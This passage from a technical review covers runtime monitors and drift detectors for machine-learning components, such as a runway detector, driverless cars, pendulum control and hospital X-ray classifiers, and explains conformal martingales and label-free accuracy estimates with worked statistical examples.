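Dario and colleagues tried all three kinds of monitor on a component that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. They used YOLOv5-n, a small object detector, and trained it further on 6,410 computer-generated images of 22 runways. The test set had 2,212 images of 79 other runways, with one runway in each image.

An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway or reported one that wasn't there. The predicted box also had to match the true one closely: the area they shared, divided by the total area they covered, had to reach 0.7 instead of the usual 0.5. By this strict standard, the detector failed on 20.2% of the images. (The paper also gives a recall of 78.1%, which would imply failures on at least 21.9%. The gap is too small to affect what follows.)

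The ODD monitor checked six numbers that describe the aircraft's position and attitude. For example, the aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and within 4 degrees of its line. The monitor did not check the weather, because the dataset has no record of it.

To build the OOD monitor, the researchers measured four properties of each training image: brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges. They fitted a statistical distribution to each property and set cut-offs at its extremes, such as the outermost 1%. The monitor rejected an image if any of its four values fell beyond a cut-off.

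The OMS monitor needed grey-box access because it used the detector's logits. The researchers collected the logits of correct detections on training images, divided them into groups and set a range for each logit in each group. Each group's ranges formed a box, and the monitor treated a new detection as suspect if its logits lay outside all the boxes.

The table gives the results per 1,000 images. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures and does not appear in the paper.

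| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 46 | 156 | 159 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 41 | 161 | 150 | 19.9% |
| OMS | 40 | 162 | 66 | 18.1% |
| ODD + OOD | 74 | 127 | 275 | 19.5% |
| ODD + OMS | 74 | 127 | 203 | 17.6% |
| OOD + OMS | 71 | 131 | 202 | 18.0% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 17.7% |

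Together the monitors cut residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.105, with an availability cost of 0.311. Dario and colleagues stress that the monitors complement one another, since each catches errors the others miss. But the combination rejects 408 of every 1,000 images to catch 97 errors, and rejecting that many at random would catch about 82. The error rate among accepted images therefore falls only from 20.2% to about 17.7%.

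The OOD monitor alone does little better than chance. It rejects 191 images and catches 41 errors, while random rejection would catch about 39. Adding it to the other two monitors also helps little. It rejects another 131 images, of which 23 are errors. That is about 18%, the same as the error rate among all the images the other two accept. By contrast, about 38% of the images the OMS monitor rejects are errors.

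The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ODD monitor. Nobody is supposed to rely on the detector outside the approved landing path, so rejecting a correct output there is arguably the right decision. The number of correct outputs lost this way also depends on how many images from outside the path the test set contains. The OOD monitor was deliberately simple, and a better one might do more. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

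### When the images are corrupted

In a second experiment, they applied five kinds of corruption to the same test images, each at three strengths, and tested the OOD and OMS monitors on the results. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so an ODD monitor could not have noticed anything. Some of the results, again per 1,000 images, show how differently the two monitors behaved:

| Corruption | Errors | Caught by OOD monitor | Caught by OMS monitor | Correct outputs rejected by OOD monitor |
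|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight noise | 319 | 319 | 39 | 679 |
| Heavy noise | 816 | 816 | 47 | 184 |
| Medium fog | 261 | 199 | 57 | 587 |
| Medium frosted blur | 386 | 60 | 62 | 134 |

The OOD monitor rejected almost every noisy image, while the OMS monitor missed about nine in ten of the errors that noise caused. Dario and colleagues explain that the OMS monitor depends on signals from the detector, so whatever disturbs the detector can disturb the monitor too. The monitor's design suggests another reason. It examines the logits of detections, so if noise hides the runway completely and the detector reports nothing, the monitor may have nothing to examine.

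However, rejecting everything is not always good. With slight noise, the detector was still right on 68% of images, and the OOD monitor rejected nearly all of those too. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such corruption is rare. That is reasonable for a faulty camera, but less reasonable for fog at an airport where it is common.

Neither monitor detected frosted blur. At medium strength, the OOD monitor rejected about 19% of images, the same share as with no corruption. An OOD monitor can only detect changes in the properties it measures, and the blur had evidently barely changed the four that this one uses. Errors were less common than average among the rejected images, so rejecting them raised the error rate among accepted images from 38.6% to about 40.6%, calculated from the paper's figures.

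Dario and colleagues recommend running the monitors in sequence. The ODD check comes first and the OOD check second, since neither needs the component's output. The component then processes the inputs that pass, and the OMS monitor checks the result. This order saves computation and leaves the OMS monitor fewer corrupted images to handle. It also makes alarms easier to interpret, because a rejection at the first step points to the operating conditions and one at the last step points to the component.

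The order of the monitors does not by itself make the system safer. If each monitor's rule is fixed and any single rejection is final, the same images get through in any order. The experiment is therefore better evidence for using different kinds of monitor than for using them in a particular order. Order could affect safety if engineers tuned the OMS monitor for images that had passed the earlier checks.

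### Monitors that share the component's weaknesses

A monitor is of little use if it fails on the same inputs as the component it monitors. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues built two monitors for a small image classifier in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022), the paper that introduced the three measures. Both monitors used the same algorithm to spot unusual features. One took its features from the classifier, and the other from an autoencoder, a separate network trained to compress and reconstruct images. The test included images with altered brightness, and the classifier was wrong on about 32% of all test images.

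The monitor that used the classifier's own features rejected 228 of every 1,000 images. About 32% of those (74) were errors, no better than picking images at random. The monitor with separate features rejected 488, including 184 errors, which reduced the error rate among accepted images to about 27%. However, it also rejected about twice as many correct outputs as the first monitor. (The percentages are calculated from the paper's figures.)

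*Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) shows mathematically how an OOD detector can miss a learned model's errors when it relies on that model's predictions. The model predicts what will happen after a control command, and the detector checks whether the predicted result looks familiar. Suppose that, as commands move away from those in the training data, the true result changes by at least m per unit, while the prediction changes by at most L, which is smaller. The gap between prediction and reality then tends to grow by at least m − L per unit. The detector continues to accept the prediction because it has hardly changed, so a model that responds less to changes in the command looks safer.

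Internal signals can still be useful. On clean runway images, the monitor that used them was the most selective of the three. But a disturbance can affect both the component and the monitor, so a system needs at least one check that relies on other information, such as a position sensor.

### What happens after a rejection

The simplest response to an unfamiliar input is to abstain, or give no answer. If a hospital's classifier abstains on an X-ray, a radiologist can read the image unaided. A moving vehicle can't do nothing. Hodge and colleagues complain that most out-of-distribution (OOD) research examines the effect on the learned component rather than how that effect spreads through the system.

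Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor on a simulated car that brakes when it detects a pedestrian in its path. They ran 53 simulations, most with some disturbance to the camera image, such as smoke or glare. The monitor stopped the car if image contrast was too low or if a detected object appeared implausibly suddenly. It performed well frame by frame, catching about three quarters of the detector's errors with an availability cost of 0.065. But it prevented only half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80%. One false alarm was enough to stop the car for the rest of the run. A car that could set off again would lose less time, so the time lost to a false alarm depends heavily on how the system recovers.

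Rejecting an input can also be dangerous. In another test, a drone had to make an emergency landing, and a monitor checked the landing zones that a neural network proposed. If the monitor rejected them all, the drone stopped its motors and opened a parachute wherever it was. Guerin and colleagues found that the monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when they counted the unsafe zones it rejected, but only about a third when they compared where the drone actually landed. Sometimes the monitor had rejected the only safe zone.

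A more active response is to fall back to a simpler controller. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, did this with a pendulum that a motor has to keep balanced upright. A neural network normally controls the motor. A monitor ignores the network's reasoning and looks only at the pendulum's state x, which consists of its angles and speeds. The engineers calculated a matrix P such that a conventional controller should be able to recover from any state with

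xᵀPx < 1

When the value reaches 1, the conventional controller takes over. It returns control to the network once the value is below 0.1, and the gap between the two thresholds prevents constant switching. The monitor also intervenes if the network's commands arrive late, and it runs in an isolated part of the computer so that a fault in the network's software can't disable it. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the conventional controller restored its balance.

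According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the backup need not match the network's abilities, as long as it is simple enough to verify and can keep the system safe. The pendulum is an easy case because sensors measure its state directly. Engineers have no comparably simple program for finding a runway in a photograph, so the backup for a vision system has to use other instruments or abandon the landing.

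The remaining option is to hand the case to a person, which works only if someone is free to take it. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Cars stood in the road waiting for an answer.

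According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a filing to the state regulator, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. After 96% of those stops, the car moved off without anyone having to fetch it. But one stationary car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide, or about one for every 43.

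That ratio may be ample when cars need help one at a time, but it fails when a single event leaves hundreds of them needing help at once. Unfamiliar conditions often affect a whole fleet together, so a company can learn little from an average rejection rate about how many people it needs on hand. Waymo responded by improving its staffing for major incidents and by sending cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively and need less help. This should shorten the queue of requests, but it also means that people check fewer of the cars' decisions.

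## How can a monitor tell that the stream of inputs has changed?

Suppose hospital B takes 1,000 chest X-rays a month, and about 20 of them usually show pneumonia. One winter month, 60 do. Each of these images resembles pneumonia images from the training set, so an OOD detector should accept them all. Only the frequency of pneumonia has changed, and a monitor can detect this only by examining many images together. In *Failing Loudly*, an early comparison of methods for detecting changed data, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) simulated the reverse case by removing images of one class from a test set, which they call a knock-out shift.

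The images themselves can also change too slightly for anyone to notice in a single image. Suppose an OOD detector normally flags 5% of ordinary images, and after an update to the scanner's software it flags 8%. One flag is little evidence of a change, but 80 flags in 1,000 images is more than four standard deviations above the usual 50. A score that is too unreliable for decisions about one patient can therefore help detect a change in the stream.

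### Comparing two batches

A two-sample test compares a batch of old data with a batch of new data. It produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both batches came from the same distribution. A test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the p-value is below 0.05.

The **Kolmogorov-Smirnov test** works on one feature, such as brightness. Write F(z) for the share of a batch with a value of z or less. The test finds the largest gap between the two batches:

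Z = max_z | F_old(z) − F_new(z) |

If 30% of old images and 42% of new ones have a brightness below 100, and the gap is smaller at every other brightness threshold, then Z is 0.12.

**Maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD) compares many features at once. It uses a similarity function k, which is 1 for two identical images and falls towards 0 as they become more different:

MMD² = average k(old, old′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 × average k(old, new)

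If nothing has changed, a new image is about as similar to an old one as two old ones are to each other, and the result is near zero. To get a p-value, the engineer shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times and counts how often the shuffled data gives a result at least as large. The method compares every pair of images, so it is slow for large batches, and Rabanser and colleagues used it on at most 1,000 new images.

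The third method is a **domain classifier**, a model trained to tell old data from new. The engineer trains it on half of the old data and half of the new, then tests it on the rest. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess. In a test on 100 old and 100 new inputs, it would then get at least 120 right by luck about 3 times in 1,000.

These tests work poorly on raw images, which have thousands of pixels, so Rabanser and colleagues first reduced each image to a few numbers. They tried several methods on small photographs and handwritten digits. The best was to run the images through a classifier already trained on the old data, then apply a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to each of the probabilities it returned. A hospital with black-box access can use this method if the component returns probabilities. The method can't detect a change in the images that leaves the distribution of outputs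 the same.

The domain classifier's advantage is that it can show an engineer which images look most typical of the new data. Rabanser and colleagues suggest having an expert label these images and checking the monitored component's predictions against the labels, as a rough test of whether the change is harmful. But these images are chosen for being extreme, so errors on them may exaggerate the harm.

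### SafeML

SafeML is a family of monitors that compare the distribution of incoming data with that of the training data and treat a large distance as a reason to distrust the component. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, use the Wasserstein distance. If one distribution is a pile of earth and the other is the shape it should have, this is the smallest average distance that the earth has to move:

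W(P, Q) = min over γ of E_γ ‖x − y‖

Here γ is any plan for moving P onto Q, x is where a bit of earth starts and y is where it ends up. For a single feature, W is the area between the two cumulative curves, whereas the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses only the largest vertical gap. If every image becomes 5 units brighter, W is 5.

A distance of 5 between the new data and the training data could still be normal variation. To check, SafeML draws many samples by bootstrapping (random resampling) and measures how far each is from the training data. The p-value is the share of these samples that are at least as far away as the new data.

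Arshadizadeh and colleagues tried this in a simulation of a platoon, in which automated vehicles follow one driven by a person. A network reads speed signs, and SafeML compares the red, green and blue values of the incoming images with those of the training images. If the p-value for any colour is 0.01 or less, the monitor marks the reading as unreliable. A Bayesian network, which models how causes and effects depend on one another, then combines this result with information about speed, spacing and sensor quality. If the sign reading is unreliable, the vehicle can fall back to a simpler form of cruise control.

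The p-value does not measure how likely the reading is to be wrong, because a misread sign can have ordinary colours. With three tests at the 1% level, up to 3% of readings would also trigger an alarm when nothing had changed.

### Too many tests and too much data

The same problem is much worse for a monitor that runs many tests every day. Suppose the hospital tracks 50 features, such as brightness, contrast and patient age, and tests each one daily at the 5% level. When nothing has changed, the hospital gets an average of 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 false alarms a day. If the features are independent, it gets at least one false alarm on 92% of days.

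The Bonferroni correction, which Rabanser and colleagues used, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. A feature then triggers an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.05/50 = 0.001, so the chance of any false alarm on a given day is at most 5%. That still allows about 18 days a year with a false alarm. The hospital could divide again by 365, but then it would have to decide in advance how long to monitor, and the stricter threshold would make real changes take longer to detect.

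Large batches cause the opposite problem, alarms that are correct but useless. With n images in each batch, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test at the 5% level raises an alarm when Z exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n), which is 0.061 for 1,000 images and 0.0019 for a million. With a million images, a shift of a fifth of a percentage point in the share of dark images is enough to raise an alarm. Real data is never exactly the same from one month to the next, so a busy system would raise an alarm at almost every test. The p-value measures the strength of the evidence for a difference, so the engineer has to look at Z for its size.

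### Testing by betting

A method called testing by betting deals with the repeated tests. It works like this:

1. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1.
2. Before each new case arrives, the gambler chooses a bet, using only earlier cases.
3. The case arrives and multiplies the gambler's wealth by a factor b. The rules allow only bets for which b averages at most 1 if nothing has changed.
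4. The monitor raises an alarm if wealth ever reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm probability that the hospital will accept. For α = 0.01, the alarm comes at 100.

If nothing has changed, the gambler is playing a fair or losing game and is unlikely to get rich. Ville's inequality makes this exact:

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 100, and let q be the chance of reaching it. The average final wealth is then at least 100q. No strategy in a fair game can raise the average above the starting wealth of 1, so q is at most 1/100. This limit applies to the monitor's entire run, however often someone checks it, and nobody has to set an end date.

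The gambler needs something to bet on whose behaviour is known when nothing has changed. A **conformal test martingale** uses ranks. ("Martingale" is the mathematical name for wealth in a fair game.) The monitor gives each case a score, such as how unsure the classifier is, and calculates where that score ranks among earlier ones. If it is higher than 800 of 1,000 earlier scores, its conformal p-value is about 0.8. When nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and averages ½, whatever the scores look like. A fair bet is

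b = 1 + η(p − ½)

where η, between −2 and 2, is the size and direction of the bet. A gambler who has noticed that recent scores rank high chooses a positive η and wins whenever p is above ½. Unlike a two-sample test at the 5% level, a high or low p raises no alarm on its own. It only changes the gambler's wealth.

### When new data joins the old

In the standard version, each new score joins the pool that later scores are ranked against. This keeps the ranks independent of one another when nothing has changed, and the guarantee relies on that independence. After a change, however, the pool fills up with changed data, so the evidence from each new case shrinks even though the change is as large as ever. Suppose the pool holds 1,000 old scores and a typical new score is higher than 80% of them. The first new cases have an average p of about 0.8. Because a new score is, on average, higher than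 only half of the other new ones, the average p falls to 0.65 once 1,000 new scores have joined and to 0.575 after 3,000.

*Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) calls this test-time contamination. It can make a monitor miss serious changes. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) ran standard conformal martingales 50 times on data whose class frequencies suddenly changed. The martingales did better when the change came some way into deployment, with more old data in the pool. Even then, only a small fraction of runs detected a change that cut the classifier's accuracy by more than 10%.

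Comparing every new score with the same fixed set of old ones breaks the guarantee. By chance, 1,000 reference scores might be slightly low, so that new scores have an average p of 0.51 even though nothing has changed. This error would fade if the pool of reference scores grew, but with a fixed set it remains, so a gambler who discovers it can win a little on average from each case and eventually set off a false alarm.

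Shaer and colleagues keep the fixed reference and charge the gambler for its possible error. In the notation of Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, their bet is

b = 1 + κ(η(p − ½) − |η|ε)

where η now lies between −1 and 1. The charge |η|ε grows with the size of the bet, and the gambler pays it whether the bet wins or loses. The value of ε comes from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With n reference scores,

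ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

and the probability is at least 1 − δ that the reference set's cumulative curve lies within ε of the true one everywhere. The factor κ = 1/(½ + ε) keeps b between 0 and 2.

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 reference scores and chooses δ = 0.05. Then ε is about 0.043 and κ about 1.84. After a change, let every score have p = 0.8, and let the gambler bet η = 0.5 each time. Each case multiplies wealth by

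b = 1 + 1.84 × (0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.043) ≈ 1.237

Wealth is about 87 after 21 cases and about 107 after 22, so a monitor with α = 0.01 raises the alarm at the 22nd case. This example simplifies by holding p constant. Real values would vary, and one case with p = 0.2 would reduce the wealth so far by about a third. A real monitor also has to learn η from the data, starting at zero.

The charge has little effect here. If the hospital knew the true distribution exactly, ε would be 0, κ would be 2, and the alarm would come after 18 cases. With only 100 reference scores, it would come after 38. The charge has more effect when the change is small, because the average p has to differ from ½ by more than ε before the gambler can expect to profit. Shaer and colleagues tested their detector on ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. It was faster than the standard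 version when it had about 500 or more reference images.

### How strong the guarantee is

The 1% limit on false alarms holds only if the reference set is a good one, meaning that its curve really does lie within ε of the truth. There is a chance of up to δ that it does not. The overall limit is therefore

α + (1 − α)δ = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 ≈ 0.06

so a hospital that thought it had accepted a 1% risk of a false alarm could have one of almost 6%. Running the monitor for longer does not correct a misleading reference set. In this example, though, the remedy is cheap. With δ = 0.001 the overall limit falls to 1.1%, and the alarm comes after 24 cases instead of 22.

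Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, point out that Shaer and colleagues used α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1 in their simulations, which limits the overall false-alarm rate to 14.5%. This is an upper limit, so the actual rate may have been lower. In Kuang and Xia's own simulation with continuous scores, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

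Tied scores are more dangerous. Kuang and Xia ran the published code on scores that were 0 or 1 with equal probability, and it raised a false alarm in all 5,000 runs, although the distribution never changed. The code counts a tied reference score as lower, so a 0 gets p = 0.5 and a 1 gets p = 1, and the average p is 0.75 instead of 0.5. A black-box component that returns only a label or a rounded score will produce many ties. Breaking them at random avoids the problem.

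Kuang and Xia propose a detector that does without δ. The n reference scores divide the scale into n + 1 gaps. If nothing has changed, the probability that new case number t falls into gap j is

(1 + N_j) / (n + t)

where N_j is how many earlier new cases fell into the same gap. The gambler bets against these probabilities, which already allow for the reference set being slightly off, so no extra charge is necessary. On small photographs with only 30 reference images, this detector caught 80% of changes within 23 images, compared with 3,757 for the detector from Shaer and colleagues. With 1,000 reference scores the advantage was smaller, between 10% and 23% fewer cases. The probabilities do adapt to new data as it arrives, so a mild form of contamination returns, and the average evidence per case has halved by the time there are as many new cases as reference scores.

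Kuang and Xia also found that the bet on p − ½ misses some changes. Suppose a new scanner makes some images clearer and others worse, so that the classifier is very sure or very unsure more often than before. High and low ranks both become more common, but the average stays at ½, so the bet wins nothing on average. In simulations of such changes, both the standard detector and the one from Shaer and colleagues caught almost none within 1,000 cases. A bet on how far p is from the middle caught nearly all of them. A monitor can divide its starting wealth between the two kinds of bet, which delays detection by only a few cases. The open-source library MAPIE offers another martingale, described in *Online martingale exchangeability tests for a deployed classifier*. It estimates the whole distribution of p-values as it goes and needs a warm-up period to do so.

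Waiting longer can't make up for a small reference set. The hospital can learn more about the new data from a longer stream, but it still has only n scores from the old data. Kuang and Xia use this to limit the chance that a detector ever notices a change, if it controls false alarms at 5% whatever the distribution of scores. If scores follow a bell curve and rise by a tenth of a standard deviation, their formula gives at most a 26% chance of ever detecting the change with 100 reference scores, and at most 94% with 1,000.

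### When the change comes late

Most deployed components work normally for a long time before anything goes wrong, and a gambler who keeps betting during that time loses money. In the worked example, a case with p = ½ multiplies wealth by 0.96, because the gambler pays the charge and wins nothing. After 1,000 such cases almost nothing is left, and the gambler has to win it all back before the alarm can sound. Nobody knows when the change will come, so the gambler can't avoid the loss by waiting until then to bet. Shaer and colleagues reduce the loss by cancelling bets below a certain size. The engineer has to choose that cutoff, and the best choice depends on the unknown date of the change.

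Liu and colleagues divide the starting wealth among many gamblers, one for each case in the stream. The gambler assigned to case s keeps a share π_s in cash until that case arrives and only then starts to bet. The shares are

π_s = ln 2 × ( 1/ln(s + 1) − 1/ln(s + 2) )

The gamblers' starting stakes add up to 1, so their combined wealth still satisfies Ville's inequality. The stakes shrink slowly from one gambler to the next, so even a gambler who starts late has something to bet with. Whenever the change comes, one gambler is just starting and has not yet lost anything.

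The table continues the worked example, with p = 0.5 for every case before the change, p = 0.8 for every case after it, and η = 0.5 throughout. Its numbers are calculated from the formulas.

| Ordinary cases before the change | Delay with one gambler | Delay with a new gambler at every case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | at most 27 |
| 1,000 | 212 | at most 75 |
| 10,000 | 1,921 | at most 88 |

With one gambler, the delay in detecting a change grows in proportion to the number of ordinary cases before it. With restarts, the delay grows roughly with the logarithm of that number, so ten times as many ordinary cases add only 13 cases to the delay. The actual detector doesn't fix η either. Each gambler divides its money between cash, a bet that scores will rise and a bet that they will fall, and gradually shifts it towards the mixture that would have earned the most so far. The engineer chooses only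 α and δ.

Liu and colleagues prove that no detector that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm can improve on logarithmic growth, even if it is given the exact distributions of the data before and after the change. The total false-alarm risk α must be spread over an endless stream, so less of it is available for later stretches, and the detector needs stronger evidence to raise an alarm as time goes on.

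Their experimental results match the theory. On simulated scores that rose by one standard deviation, the detector from Shaer and colleagues had a median delay of 24 cases when the change was immediate and 216 when it came after 4,000 cases. On ImageNet photographs, with 1,000 reference images and a change after 8,000 clean ones, it needed a median of 245 corrupted images to detect the change, while the new detector needed 51. Across all the settings, the new detector was about two to five times faster when the change came latest. It had little or no advantage when the simulated scores changed immediately.

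The proofs assume a sudden change to a new, stable distribution, although the experiments also included gradual drift. The detector depends on a fixed score and on the average p moving by more than ε, so it too can miss changes in spread. The total computation over T cases grows slightly faster than T², which might be a problem for a service that handles millions of requests.

A hospital that can accept an occasional false alarm can set a minimum for the average run length, which is the average number of cases before a false alarm, instead of limiting the chance of ever raising one. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) compares the two approaches. A hospital with 100 X-rays a day might accept one false alarm per 10,000 cases on average, or about one every 100 days. In return, the detector does not have to become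 stricter over time.

An average can hide many early false alarms if a few very long runs balance them out. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's detector therefore also limits the chance of a false alarm within the first m cases, in this example to m/10,000, or 1% for the first 100. They too restart the betting at every case. They show that the delay of older conformal detectors can grow with the square root of the chosen run length, while the delay of theirs grows only with its logarithm. This guarantee seems more practical for a component whose alarms lead to a quick check by an engineer. A limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm makes more sense if each alarm takes the component out of service.

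### Adapting to mild changes

All these detectors raise an alarm about any change they can detect, whether or not it does harm. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If more young adults start coming to the hospital, the model should still work, because its training data included plenty of them and their risk is easier to predict. It may fail if the new patients are much older than anyone in the training data, or if a new microbe affects children especially severely.

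WATCH runs two conformal martingales side by side. One examines only the inputs, such as the patient's age. The other examines the model's errors, for instance the difference between the predicted and the actual outcome. When the input martingale detects a change, WATCH begins to reweight the old cases so that they resemble the new ones. The weight for a case with input x is

w(x) = (frequency of x in the new data) / (frequency of x in the old data)

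and WATCH estimates it by training a classifier to tell old data from new. Suppose patients under 40 were 20% of the old cases and are 60% of the new ones. Each young patient in the reference set then gets a weight of 3 and each older patient a weight of 0.5. When WATCH ranks the error for a new patient, it counts the old errors with these weights.

If only the mix of patients has changed, the weighted ranks are again spread evenly and the gambler wins nothing. Reweighting can't help with patients older than anyone in the reference set, because there are no similar cases to give more weight to. It also can't help if the right answer for a given patient has changed. In both cases the errors still look unusual, the gambler's wealth grows, and WATCH raises an alarm. If the input martingale has also detected a change, the cause is probably that the new inputs are too different from the old ones;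 otherwise, the relation between inputs and answers has probably changed.

Prinster and colleagues tested this by brightening small photographs. When they slightly brightened fewer than half of the images, a standard conformal martingale soon raised an alarm and WATCH did not. When they brightened 60% of the images more strongly, WATCH's wealth rose but stayed below the alarm threshold. At the strongest level, with 70% brightened, WATCH raised the alarm. On three tabular datasets where the right answers changed, WATCH was over three times faster than a betting test applied directly to error rates. The standard martingale was just as fast as WATCH, so the benefit of reweighting is that it reduces unnecessary alarms.

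Unlike detectors based only on inputs or outputs, WATCH needs the correct answer for each case, so it can't react to a missed case of sepsis until someone has confirmed the diagnosis. Its false-alarm guarantee also assumes that the estimated weights are right. If they are wrong, an alarm may mean only that the reweighting failed. Prinster and colleagues later corrected their general theorem, which had left out a necessary assumption, and say that the correction does not affect the practical method. Another reason to treat the guarantee as approximate is that, once WATCH starts to adapt, it compares all later cases with one fixed reference set and doesn't account for that set's error. Shaer and colleagues, including Prinster, later showed that this shortcut can increase false alarms.

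## Can accuracy be tracked when the correct answers are missing or late?

While a hospital waits for the confirmed diagnoses that WATCH needs, it has only the new X-rays and the classifier's outputs. Several methods estimate accuracy from these alone, but each depends on an assumption about what has changed, and the same data can't confirm it.

### Why some assumption is needed

Suppose a component answers yes or no and is right on 90% of cases. In a second world with the same inputs but every correct answer reversed, it would give the same outputs with the same confidence and be right on only 10% of cases. A monitor that receives only inputs and outputs would get identical data in both worlds, so it would have to give the same accuracy estimate in both. That estimate would be off by at least 40 percentage points in at least one of them.

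In general, a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabeled data can't be worked out without further assumptions. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves this even for someone who knows the old data's full distribution, labels included, and exactly how often each new input occurs. That person can work out the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if some assumption fixes P(y|x), the probability of each answer for a given new input. Anyone who knew P(y|x) could build the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as the original task.

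Two reasonable assumptions about how the data changed can also give different estimates of the error rate. Suppose a classifier at hospital A reports pneumonia whenever it finds the hazy patch from the earlier example. Among 1,000 patients, it is wrong about 90 who have a patch without pneumonia and 20 who have pneumonia without a patch, an error rate of 11%. At hospital B, the patch appears on 114 images in 1,000 instead of 170. If pneumonia is rarer there but looks the same (label shift), the error rate is 10.2%. If patches are rarer but indicate pneumonia as often as before (covariate shift), it is 8.2%. The images are the same in both cases, so they can't show which figure is right.

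### Estimates from confidence

The simplest estimate is **average confidence**. If the classifier's highest probability averages 0.87 over 1,000 new X-rays, the estimated accuracy is 87%. This works if the classifier is calibrated, meaning it is right on 80% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.8, and so on. Many networks are overconfident, so engineers often apply temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number chosen on labelled data to make confidence match accuracy. Dividing the logits 4, 1 and 0 by 2, for example, lowers the top probability from 0.94 to 0.74.

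Confidence scores calibrated on old data are often miscalibrated on new data. When Garg and colleagues used average confidence to estimate accuracy on satellite images, the estimates were off by an average of 34 percentage points, and by 13 after temperature scaling. The open-source tool NannyML also estimates performance from confidence. Solozobov (2026) warns in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* that such estimates are usually too high after the correct answers change, when users need them most.

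**Importance weighting** reweights old cases with known answers to match the new mix of patients, as WATCH does. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 5% of patients under 40 and 15% of older ones. If young patients go from 20% of the total to 60%, the estimated error rate falls from 13% to 9%. The method assumes covariate shift and no new kinds of patient. The estimate fails if a new strain makes pneumonia look different in young patients, because the 5% is then out of date. Assuming label shift instead would mean weighting cases by diagnosis. In the example with the patches, weighting by image gives 8.2% and weighting by diagnosis gives 10.2%.

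Garg and colleagues propose **average thresholded confidence** (ATC). Write s(x) for the component's confidence on input x. On old, labelled data, the engineer finds a threshold t such that the share of cases below it equals the error rate:

P_old( s(x) < t ) = P_old( f(x) ≠ y )

The estimated error rate on new data is the share of new cases below the same threshold:

estimated error = P_new( s(x) < t )

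Suppose a component is wrong on 10% of the labelled cases, and its confidence is below 0.7 on 10% of all the labelled cases. The threshold is then 0.7. If its confidence is below 0.7 on 18% of cases in deployment, its estimated accuracy is 82%.

The component may be right on half of the cases below 0.7, as long as it is wrong on an equal number of cases above 0.7. When the data changes, ATC's estimate is accurate only if these two numbers remain equal. They don't if radiologists start to record a familiar faint patch differently. The component's confidence doesn't change, so ATC's estimate stays at 90%, however many of the answers are now wrong.

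ATC can also fail when the right answers stay the same. Garg and colleagues analysed a simple classifier that uses one reliable feature and one that is only correlated with the right answer. ATC estimated accuracy exactly when only that correlation changed, but it could overestimate accuracy when the reliable feature stopped taking its more extreme values.

### Estimates from disagreement

Another approach is to train two networks on the same data with different random settings and use the share of new cases on which they disagree as the estimated error rate. Suppose each network is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no cases. They could disagree on anywhere from 0% of cases, if they make all the same mistakes, to 20%, if they share none. The estimate is right only if they share exactly half of their errors. Two networks trained on the same X-rays could easily misread a new scanner's images in the same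 way, and the estimate would then be too low.

Garg and colleagues compared these methods on many datasets and checked the estimates against hidden labels. The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy, after temperature scaling.

| New data | Average confidence | Importance weighting | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural changes | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
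| ImageNet, corrupted images | 8.5 | 10.1 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Product reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Animals, same kinds as in training | 10.5 | 11.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
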